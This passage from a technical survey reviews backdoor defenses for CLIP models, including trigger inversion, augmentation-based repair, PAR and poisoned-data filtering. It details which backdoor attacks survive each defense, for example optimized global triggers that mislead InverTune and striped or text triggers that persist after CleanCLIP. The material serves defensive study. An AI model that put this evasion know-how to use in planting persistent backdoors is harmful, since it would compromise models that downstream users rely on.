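InverTune, by contrast, works on a finished model. Sun, Li and colleagues, who presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, say it works under "minimal attacker assumptions". The defender has the backdoored CLIP model and 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs but does not know the trigger or the target. But the method assumes that the backdoor is in the image encoder and that the trigger is in the image.

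Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class. This is awkward for CLIP, which accepts any caption and so has no fixed list of classes. InverTune instead begins with a single search to identify the target.

**Identifying the target.** The search looks for a universal adversarial perturbation, one change r that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. Write I(x) for the embedding of image x, T_k for the caption embedding of class k, and y for the correct class. The search maximizes

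$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{k\ne y}\cos\big(I(x+r),T_k\big)-\cos\big(I(x+r),T_y\big)\Big].$$

The formula favors no particular wrong class. InverTune then compares how often the model predicts each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with and without r, and takes the class with the largest increase as the target. The idea is that a backdoor creates one especially easy way to mislead the model, which the search will exploit. When Sun and colleagues tried this on dual-embedding BadCLIP with "mushroom" as the target, the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest increase was 2.13 points, for agaric, another fungus.

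They also give a theoretical argument. If the trigger shifts every image embedding by roughly the same vector v, and moving along v is the most efficient way to get closer to any wrong caption, then the best r must produce the same shift as the trigger. This assumes that r can produce that shift. A change confined to a small region might not be able to, even if a change to the whole image can. The formula doesn't restrict the shape of r, but the search uses a localized patch, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GARD*, which proposes a competing defense.

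**Inverting the trigger.** InverTune next looks for a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but only for the suspected target. It minimizes

$$5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the altered image matches the target caption better than the other captions. The second keeps the altered image's embedding close to the original photograph's, so the search uses both text and image embeddings. The third penalizes visible differences between the two images, and the last is the mask penalty.

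Sun and colleagues varied the weight of the mask penalty and measured how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target. They used several attacks, including BadEncoder, which tampers directly with an image encoder and has a white square as its trigger.

| Attack | Real trigger | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 83.73% | 48.75% | 43.32% |
| BadEncoder | patch | 75.58% | 65.23% | 62.52% |
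| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | optimized patch | 89.72% | 59.86% | 20.83% |
| Blended | whole image | 90.21% | 20.02% | 10.02% |
| SIG | whole image | 76.38% | 12.44% | 0.05% |
| WaNet | whole image | 90.81% | 30.06% | 20.03% |

InverTune uses the lowest of these weights, at which the search finds a working trigger for all six attacks. Multiplying that weight by five impairs recovery of the three global triggers far more than recovery of the three patches. A size penalty therefore restricts which backdoors a search can invert, but a designer can largely avoid the problem by keeping the penalty low.

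InverTune then runs clean photographs and copies with the reconstructed trigger through the encoder. It finds the layers whose average activations differ most between the two sets, and within those layers the group of neurons that responds most strongly to the trigger. It trains only these neurons to respond to a triggered image as they do to a clean one. A second loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and their captions close to their original values. The training takes 200 steps and 64 images.

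On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, InverTune reduced attack success for dual-embedding BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. For the other five attacks, attack success fell from between 80% and 96% to at most 1.02%. The average reduction was 89.88 points; the abstract's figure of 97.87% is for BadCLIP alone. Blended, SIG and WaNet all ended below 0.3%, so InverTune can remove some global triggers.

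Sun and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks based on dual-embedding BadCLIP and designed to hinder the inversion. InverTune still identified the target of both attacks. One attack made the reconstructed trigger less effective, but after tuning, both had success rates of at most 0.13%.

Every step after the first depends on having the correct target label. Sun and colleagues showed this by giving InverTune wrong labels for a model whose real target was "mushroom".

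| Label given to InverTune | Attack success afterward |
|---|---|
| mushroom (correct) | 0.49% |
| agaric | 0.97% |
| maillot | 49.38% |
| cardigan | 57.56% |
| bee | 78.88% |

A near-synonym of the target label worked well enough, but an unrelated label left most of the backdoor in place. This problem was hypothetical for Sun and colleagues because InverTune had found the right target for all six attacks in their main tests.

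### Banana or screen

Wang and colleagues found a case in which it does not. They built a dual-embedding BadCLIP model with "banana" as the target and ran InverTune on it. The model classified 76.34% of images as bananas when the adversarial patch from InverTune's first step was added, so InverTune identified the target correctly.

They then replaced the attack's optimized patch with an optimized trigger spread over the whole image. The target was still "banana", and the new backdoor worked 93.77% of the time. InverTune now identified "screen" as the target, because its patch made the model classify 72.95% of images as screens. The rest of the procedure used this wrong label, and the attack still succeeded 72.62% of the time afterward.

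To find out which step had failed, Wang and colleagues reran InverTune on the modified attack and supplied the target, "banana".

| Trigger | Target used by InverTune | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | screen (identified automatically) | 93.77% | 72.62% | 54.59% |
| Global | banana (supplied) | 93.77% | 3.45% | 54.59% |

Identification failed when the trigger changed from local to global and the target stayed the same. Changing only the label for the global trigger then lowered the remaining attack success by 69 points. The inversion and tuning steps can therefore handle this trigger, and the failure comes mainly from using a patch to identify the target. This fits the low mask penalty in the second step and the earlier test with wrong labels, in which "bee" left about as much of the backdoor as "screen" did here.

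The defender would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. A rise to 73% for "screen" looks almost as convincing as a rise to 76% for "banana", and InverTune doesn't check whether the label makes sense.

This test covered only one target and one pair of triggers, and the researchers who ran it had a rival method to promote, so we can't tell from it how often the problem occurs. But the comparison with a supplied label is hard to dismiss, because nothing else changed.

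### BadVision

BadVision, the attack introduced in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, is a second example. Its trigger is a perturbation of the whole image that is too faint to see. One version of the attack only causes errors. In the targeted version, a triggered image gets nearly the same embedding as a picture chosen by the attacker, so a chatbot that uses the encoder fluently describes the wrong picture and keeps answering questions about it. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

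Neural Cleanse does not apply to this attack, whatever the size of the trigger, because the target is an image and the encoder may not yet be part of a classifier.

Wang and colleagues tested BadVision in zero-shot classification, with "mushroom" as the target class. InverTune incorrectly identified "maraca" as the target. Its patch raised the share of images classified as maracas from 0.126% to 8.68%, while the share classified as mushrooms rose only from 0.296% to 1.012% and ranked seventh. After the defense, the attack still succeeded 55.70% of the time, down from 99.56%.

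The signal was much weaker this time, but a weak signal can still give the right label. InverTune correctly identified BadEncoder's target from a rise of only 4.2 points, so a defender who rejected weak signals would also have rejected that correct result.

The cause is less certain for BadVision than for the banana experiment, because Wang and colleagues did not report a run with the correct label. BadVision also trains the encoder to ignore perturbations other than its trigger, which could cause a search for a trigger of any shape to fail. Still, a separate test on the same kind of encoder gives some evidence that shape matters. An optimized patch raised the probability of the target by 0.03 points, while a faint perturbation of the whole image raised it by 30.61 points.

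InverTune works against some global triggers. On the same CLIP architecture, Wang and colleagues measured a remaining attack success rate of 1.98% for Blended and 9.91% for SIG. These triggers use fixed patterns, whereas the two that defeated InverTune were optimized perturbations. A fixed pattern may leave a broader weakness that a patch can also exploit. Neural Cleanse found a small mask for a blended trigger, which suggests this, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

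### CLIP-Inspector

If searching for a patch is a poor way to find faint global triggers, a defense can search for a faint global change instead. CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues designed for prompt-tuned models, does this.

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task without changing either encoder. In one version, a small added network reads the image embedding and produces part of the input to the text encoder, replacing fixed words such as "a photo of a". A company might pay an outside provider to train this network, and a dishonest provider can put a backdoor in it, as in the prompt BadCLIP attack. The trigger then barely changes the image embedding, but it changes the network's output enough to move the text embeddings. A defense that examines only the encoders will miss this backdoor because it is in the added network.

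CLIP-Inspector tries each candidate class c in turn. Write s_k(x) for the cosine similarity between image x and class k, and D for a set of images. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}.$$

The expression in brackets is the lead of class c over its closest competitor. The perturbation can cover every pixel, but the limit prevents any color value from changing by more than 4/255 of the full range. Neural Cleanse instead penalizes the area of the perturbation and lets a few pixels change completely.

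D contains 1,000 unlabeled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. A planted trigger usually works on any picture, so these out-of-distribution images are sufficient and the auditor never needs the customer's data. Using images from the task itself raised the success rate of the reconstructed triggers only from 95.3% to 98.6%.

A class is suspicious if its perturbation succeeds on many new images and was easy to find. CLIP-Inspector measures both relative to the other classes, in standard deviations:

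$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c).$$

It then standardizes these scores and reports a backdoor if the highest is at least 2. Checking 50 classes takes less than an hour on one data-center GPU, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse.

Jindal and colleagues tested it on one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. It classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, or 94%. A method that flagged every model would have scored 80%, because 40 of the 50 had backdoors, so the AUROC of 0.973 is a better measure of its quality. It identified the right target in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. Pixel Backdoor, an inversion method that penalizes the number of changed pixels, did so in 24 and had an AUROC of 0.687.

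CLIP-Inspector can detect triggers that change an image more than its search allows. The blended trigger changed color values by at least 40/255, ten times the search limit, and CLIP-Inspector found the target in all ten cases. It also found the target in eight of the ten cases with a warping trigger. None of the four main attacks used a small opaque patch, so these results don't measure how well it detects the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was built for. In a smaller test, it identified the target in all three models with backdoored image encoders. The triggers were random noise, a triangle and a piece of text, each blended into the image.

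The method also requires the auditor to have full access to the weights and a list of classes that includes the target, and the model must be able to tell the classes apart. The method's three errors were all on datasets where CLIP performs poorly. It flagged a clean model for aircraft types and missed backdoors in models for textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues did not test concept triggers and wrote that nobody had demonstrated them on CLIP, although Hu and colleagues had done so in 2025.

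The reconstructed perturbation can also help repair a model. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on correctly labeled images that contained it. The average attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The rate fell only to 47% when they used a perturbation for the wrong class, and only to 64.6% when they trained on clean images alone. As with InverTune, the repair depends on identifying the right target.

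Jindal and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, a version of prompt BadCLIP modified to resist the search. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten backdoored models. They excluded one of the other two because its reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images, but the same rule would also exclude one of the eight, leaving seven. The modification also weakened the attack. On the classes used in training, its average success rate before any repair was 64%, compared with 99% for the original attack.

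## Defenses that rely on image augmentation

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger, by fine-tuning the trained model on clean data. This may do little on its own. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs with the usual CLIP loss, the patch, blended-noise and warp triggers still produced the target at least 98% of the time. Clean pairs never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts its link to the target. Their defense, CleanCLIP, therefore adds a second loss that compares each image with an altered copy of itself.

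### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP creates the altered copies through augmentation. It distorts images with AutoAugment, a standard collection of strong transformations such as rotations and color changes, and edits captions, for example by swapping or deleting words.

Write Ĩ_j and T̃_j for the embeddings of the altered versions of image j and caption j. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

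and CleanCLIP minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}$, normally with λ = 1. The first fraction is the probability of picking out image j's own copy among the copies of all N images in the batch. The second does the same for captions. Neither compares an image with a caption.

The added loss is lower when an image's embedding depends on features that survive distortion, which are mostly the image's content. Minimizing it should therefore make the embedding depend more on content and less on the trigger. This loss also uses no image-caption pairs, so it cannot reinforce a false link between a visual pattern and a word.

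As expected, for the blended trigger, the average distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, not far from the 0.4 of a clean model. Bansal and colleagues also tried each loss separately. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning loss | Noise patch | Blended noise | Warp | Noise patch, true captions | Clean accuracy |
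|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18.3–19.3% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Augmentation loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18.1–19.0% |

The augmentation loss weakens the backdoor, but used alone it also damages the match between images and captions and lowers clean accuracy by roughly a third. The CLIP loss preserves that match. On OpenAI's much stronger public model, with a noise patch as the trigger and 250,000 clean pairs for fine-tuning, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

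Bansal and colleagues conclude that their defense assumes nothing about the kind of attack, its target or the number of poisoned examples. The defender doesn't have to supply any information about the trigger, but the four attacks in the table use only three triggers: a patch of random noise, random noise over the whole image, and a warp. None of them contains a regular pattern such as lines, shapes or letters.

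### RoCLIP

CleanCLIP's combination of losses works poorly for preventing backdoors during pre-training. When Bansal and colleagues used it to train a model from scratch on poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, designed RoCLIP for pre-training on poisoned data.

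RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions about 2% as large as the dataset and constantly replaces the oldest ones. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the pool caption closest to it in embedding space instead of the image's own caption. A photograph of a dog will usually be matched with another caption about dogs. If the photograph has a trigger and a false caption about bananas, it will probably still be matched with a dog caption or a random one, because early in training the model has not yet learned to place the trigger near bananas, and this works against the false link. The other two passes use the original captions, because the pool captions are unreliable and using them in every pass would hurt accuracy. RoCLIP also augments the images throughout training by cropping, flipping, recoloring and blurring them, and it augments the captions.

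Yang and colleagues trained on a million image-text pairs, 150 of which had a small colored patch in the image. RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 78% to 0%. In smaller runs with 100,000 pairs, it reduced the ASR from 28% to 0.33% for a blended trigger, from 43.4% to 0.67% for a warping trigger, and from 97.3% to 0% for a clean-label attack. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, which they describe as similar, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings rose slightly.

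They also tested the two components separately against the patch, which succeeded 42.3% of the time without a defense. The pool alone reduced this to 0.67% and augmentation alone to 0.33%, so augmentation would nearly have been enough. The clean-label result also suggests that augmentation matters a lot, since the pool should match a triggered photograph of a real banana with another banana caption, which leaves the link between the trigger and "banana" intact. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the clean-label attack was the only one that augmentation stopped during training. We therefore can't infer from RoCLIP's good scores how it would do against a trigger that augmentation barely disturbs.

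### Stripes, triangles and text

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) tested both defenses on triggers with a regular structure. One was a patch of colored stripes, and the others were stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked" blended into the image. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs to try to remove it.

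| Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 75.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 82.0% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| Blended text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 59.1% |
| Warp | 99.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Clean accuracy was about 57% to 58% before the repair, 53% after CleanCLIP and 47% to 48% after RoCLIP. The RoCLIP results are less informative because Singh and colleagues adapted the method to start from a trained model, which it was not designed to do.

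The two patches give the cleanest comparison because they are the same size and differ only in pattern. Replacing noise with stripes more than quadrupled the attack success that remained after CleanCLIP. The blended triggers also differ in strength. The noise makes up 20% of each pixel and the stripes only 3%, yet the stripes survived better.

Raising λ, the weight of CleanCLIP's augmentation loss, helps only if the augmentations affect the trigger. Bansal and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.5 to 8 steadily weakened a blended noise trigger. Singh and colleagues raised it as high as 1,000 against the striped patch, but the ASR stayed about the same and clean accuracy fell.

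In the most direct test, reported in the paper's appendix, Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations and repeated the repair on two of the models.

| Trigger | Stripes among the augmentations | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended stripes | no | 61.8% | 53.1% |
| Blended stripes | yes | 0.1% | 53.3% |
| Blended text | no | 42.4% | 53.3% |
| Blended text | yes | 34.6% | 52.9% |

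CleanCLIP's loss explains this result because it trains the encoder to give an image and its augmented copy nearly the same embedding. If adding stripes is one of the augmentations, the encoder learns to embed an image almost identically with or without stripes, so a striped trigger can no longer move the image toward the target. The loss contains no such comparison for text, so any protection has to carry over from other distortions, and little of it did.

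The list of augmentations therefore acts as an unwritten threat model. CleanCLIP is likely to remove triggers that resemble an augmentation on the list, but its effect on other triggers is hard to predict. The warp trigger fits this account, since AutoAugment shifts and skews images and CleanCLIP removed the warp completely. The noise triggers fit less well. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP handles them because its augmentations include random noise, but the standard AutoAugment operations do not add noise, so the reason remains unclear. A defender cannot list every trigger pattern in advance, although some later defenses compute the perturbations they train on instead of choosing them from a list.

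CleanCLIP can defend against the striped patch if the defender accepts a larger loss of accuracy. Raising the learning rate by 50% reduced the ASR from 62.3% to 16.8% and clean accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. If we tolerate an ASR of 20%, CleanCLIP covers this attack when the limit on lost accuracy is 8 points, but not when it is 5. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger changes in the weights, because increasing the augmentation loss had not helped.

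### PAR

Their own defense, PAR (Perturb and Recover), is based on that observation. It deliberately moves the model away from its poisoned state and uses clean pairs to restore its accuracy. Let I_j⁰ and T_j⁰ be the embeddings from the original poisoned model, and I_j and T_j those from the model during repair. PAR computes the average squared distances

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^0\rVert^2,\qquad S_T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert T_j-T_j^0\rVert^2$$

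and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\big(S_I\,\mathbf 1[S_I\le\theta]+S_T\,\mathbf 1[S_T\le\theta]\big).$$

The indicator **1**[S ≤ θ] equals 1 while the distance S is at most the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. At first, training lowers the loss by pushing the embeddings away from their old positions. Once the distance exceeds θ, only the CLIP loss remains, and the model relearns to match images with captions. If the embeddings drift back within θ, training pushes them away again.

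Singh and colleagues set θ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, slightly more than a right angle from the original embeddings. A shift this large need not damage the model, because the CLIP loss depends only on the angles between images and captions. If both encoders applied the same rotation to all their embeddings, every distance from the originals could be large, but every classification would stay the same, and so would the backdoor. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, and how well PAR works has to be tested experimentally.

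The table compares it with CleanCLIP on the ResNet-50 model and on ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with a different type of image encoder. All figures are ASR after the repair.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
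| Blended stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

PAR did at least as well in every row at similar clean accuracy, with large gains on blended stripes and triangles. On the larger ViT-L/14, it removed the striped-patch backdoor entirely, while CleanCLIP left an ASR of 84.5%, but PAR's clean accuracy was about 3 points lower.

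The striped patch on ResNet-50 is the most disappointing result, because Singh and colleagues tuned the threshold on that trigger. They chose the value at which PAR's clean accuracy roughly matched CleanCLIP's, and the backdoor still worked 42.4% of the time. A higher threshold removes the backdoor but lowers accuracy somewhat further. Raising the threshold helped less on ViT-B/32, where a value of 2.3 reduced the ASR only from 50.1% to 40.6%. Replacing the clean photographs with 500,000 computer-generated image-caption pairs reduced it to 3.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%, compared with 59.8% in the poisoned model. PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP also varies with the target. When the target was "refrigerator" instead of "banana", the striped patch kept an ASR of 34.4% after PAR and 37.7% after CleanCLIP.

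PAR can also appear to work in classification but fail in retrieval, where the model picks captions for an image. After PAR on ViT-B/32, the blended triangles had an ASR of 15.9% in classification, but in retrieval, a caption naming the target was among the top five for 91.5% of triggered images. The top-five criterion is easier for an attacker to meet, but PAR reduced the other blended triggers to between 1.5% and 45.4% by the same measure.

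Singh and colleagues describe PAR as free of bias toward particular triggers, which is mostly fair because the main loss doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. However, PAR also uses two mild augmentations, random noise and blanking out 0.5% to 1% of the image, which happen to resemble a noise trigger and a small patch. These augmentations matter even for blended stripes, where the remaining ASR was 18.7% with blanking alone, 0.2% with noise alone and 0.1% with both. The learning-rate schedule matters too. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left an ASR of 25.4% for blended stripes, although clean accuracy was somewhat higher. Sun and colleagues found that PAR's original settings did not reproduce its reported performance with a larger fine-tuning set.

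A defender who repairs a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor loses accuracy either way. PAR lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 model from 59.6% to 54.3%. The one adaptive attack in the paper poisoned a repaired model a second time, because PAR might return it to its first poisoned state. PAR removed the second backdoor as well, but after two rounds of repair clean accuracy had fallen to 48.2%.

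### Triggers that resist clean fine-tuning

The structured triggers survive CleanCLIP even though Singh and colleagues did not optimize them against any model. An attacker with access to the model can optimize the trigger as well. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced dual-embedding BadCLIP, which they designed to survive this kind of repair. Its optimized patch is the same size as the noise patch, but an image that contains it is already close to real images and captions of the target, so training on clean examples of the target does little to separate them.

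They planted it in OpenAI's ResNet-50 model along with several older attacks and then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 clean pairs.

| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

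Clean data from a different source did not help much either, leaving an ASR of 87.21%. The backdoor also carried over to a classifier that Liang and colleagues trained on the embeddings with clean labels. Its ASR there was 99.14%, falling to 66.40% after CleanCLIP, while the older attacks all stayed below 0.2%.

The figure of 89.60% partly reflects how CleanCLIP was run in the original test. Singh and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to the published backdoored model with more clean data and their own tuned settings. The ASR fell to 40.1%, while clean accuracy was 53.8%, close to the 54.0% in the original test. PAR reduced the ASR to 30.4%. Dual-embedding BadCLIP is thus harder to remove than an ordinary noise patch, but by this measure it is no harder than a patch of stripes.

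*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the successor to BadCLIP, is more persistent. Its trigger looks like a small QR code, and the attacker can control the training as well as the data. The attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 99.98% after CleanCLIP and 97.05% under RoCLIP.

CleanerCLIP, a successor to CleanCLIP that uses finer-grained augmentation, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of dual-embedding BadCLIP to 1.61% but left that of an ordinary patch attack at 38.77%. The attack that best resisted CleanCLIP was therefore among the easiest for CleanerCLIP to remove. BadCLIP++ still had an ASR of 96.32%. How hard an attack is to remove depends on the defense, and a defense that stops a sophisticated attack may still fail against a simple one.

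Much of this persistence seems to depend on control over training. When Liang and colleagues left out the parts of the attack that alter the training objective, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 81.13%. This figure, though still high, is more relevant to an attacker who can only place poisoned pairs on the web. A dishonest provider of finished models could use the full attack.

The abstract of *BadCLIP++* reports an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, but the paper's own results contradict this. The ASR was below that under RoCLIP and CleanerCLIP, and it fell to 0.37% under SafeCLIP, which builds on RoCLIP and separates safe training pairs from risky ones. The SafeCLIP model had a clean accuracy of only 15.21%, but most of that loss comes from the defense, since a model trained with SafeCLIP and no attack reached only 20.94%.

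The nineteen defenses did not include PAR. Liang and colleagues support their results with a proof that clean fine-tuning does not weaken the backdoor, but the proof covers only small training steps in a region around the poisoned model. PAR would have been an informative test because it is designed to move the model far from where it started.

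## Defenses that look for signs of poisoning in data and representations

A defender can look for poisoned examples in the training data or screen incoming images for triggers instead of repairing the model. Both approaches work only if poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones.

### Latent separability

Many detectors for ordinary image classifiers assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the representations of a model trained on poisoned data. The target class should then contain one cluster of real members and another of triggered images from other classes, while every other class has only one cluster. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE use this idea. They train a classifier on the suspect data, examine its internal representations one class at a time, and remove the examples that look like a second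 cluster.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the assumption holds for a wide range of older attacks and gave two possible reasons. The model may respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs its response to everything else in the image. Or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognizes the target class, so it need not represent poisoned images and clean images of that class alike.

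Poisoned and clean images need not form separate groups in a model's representations. Qi and colleagues designed attacks in which the model has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image. The two groups then mix and the detectors fail, but the backdoor still works and clean accuracy hardly changes. Most earlier attacks of this kind required control of the whole training process. These require control of only a small part of the training data, so someone who plants images on the web could use them.

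*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on two of these attacks. On CIFAR-10, SCAn caught none of the triggered images. STRIP, which blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, missed nearly all of them.

TED-LaST extends an earlier detector, TED, which follows an image through the layers of a network. At each layer, TED ranks other examples by their distance from the image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A real cat image should have another cat image nearby at most layers, while a dog image with a trigger that makes the network predict "cat" starts out among other dog images. TED-LaST compares each image's path only with those of clean images from the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well.

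TED-LaST caught most triggered images in every test, with few false alarms, even when an attack combined several ways of hiding. An attack can therefore remove one kind of separation between triggered and clean images and leave another intact. But the attacks were developed against older detectors, so the tests don't show how well TED-LaST would detect attacks by someone who knew how it works. It also needs clean, labeled examples of every class, which CLIP's training data do not provide. Mo and colleagues left multimodal models to future work.

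### Sparse neighborhoods

Huang and colleagues found a sign of poisoning that can be detected without labels. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, embed the images, and examine random batches of 1,024. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. Training moves poisoned images to a region away from the clean ones, so a poisoned image that is alone in its batch is far from even its nearest neighbors.

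Let d_k(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbor. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of q's k nearest neighbors, a group written N_k(q):

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A score near 1 means q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors'. Here is an invented example with k = 3.

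| Image q | d₃ of q | d₃ of its three neighbors | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned, alone in the batch | 1.20 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Poisoned, with three others close by | 0.20 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | 1.00 |

A related score, DAO, raises each ratio to a power equal to the estimated number of dimensions in which the data vary around the neighbor. If that estimate is three, a ratio of 2.4 becomes 13.8.

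The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online, with poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. The table gives the AUROC of DAO, which is the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. The last column shows how removing 10% of the data changed the ASR of a ResNet-50 model.

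| Trigger | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | ASR before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.9986 | 0.9527 | 100% → 0% |
| Patch, true captions | 0.9706 | 0.7082 | 95.0% → 0% |
| Photo filter | 0.9962 | 0.9683 | 78.7% → 9.6% |
| Warp | 0.9985 | 0.9559 | 83.8% → 0.5% |
| Blended | 0.9988 | 0.8450 | 75.9% → 0.6% |
| SIG | 0.9969 | 0.9606 | 67.3% → 0.2% |

The filter discards about 230,000 pairs to remove at most 2,300 poisoned ones, but clean accuracy fell by no more than a point. Many of the other discarded pairs were junk, such as placeholders for images that no longer exist. The weaker results on ViT-B/16 matter less because a defender can clean the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any encoder on what remains. Scoring takes 15 minutes on four data-center GPUs, though training the first model takes about 100 GPU-hours.

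The sign could disappear if a batch contained many poisoned images, as in the last row of the invented example. With k = 16, the value in the paper's illustrations, this would take at least 17 poisoned images, or 1.7% of the batch. Huang and colleagues report that the neighbor distances of poisoned images shrank as the poisoned share of the batch grew, but that detection still worked with 10% of the data poisoned. An attacker is unlikely to control that much of a web-scale dataset.

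The detector also found a pattern that nobody had planted in the original dataset, which contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion to recover a matching trigger from their own model and another from a public model trained on a larger dataset. The triggers worked on 92.38% and 98.92% of ImageNet photographs, respectively, and Huang and colleagues take this as proof of an accidental backdoor. The success rates alone are weak evidence, since Jindal and colleagues found that inversion can produce a working trigger even for classes without a backdoor. But the case fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues that defenders can't distinguish a planted feature from a natural one using the data alone. Defenders also lose very little by deleting hundreds of near-identical pictures.

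### Safe and risky pairs

A poisoned pair usually has a false caption. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, use this mismatch in SafeCLIP. The difficulty is timing. Even with only 0.01% of the data poisoned, a single ordinary pass through the data makes poisoned pairs match as well as clean ones, so the defense has to separate them before normal training starts:

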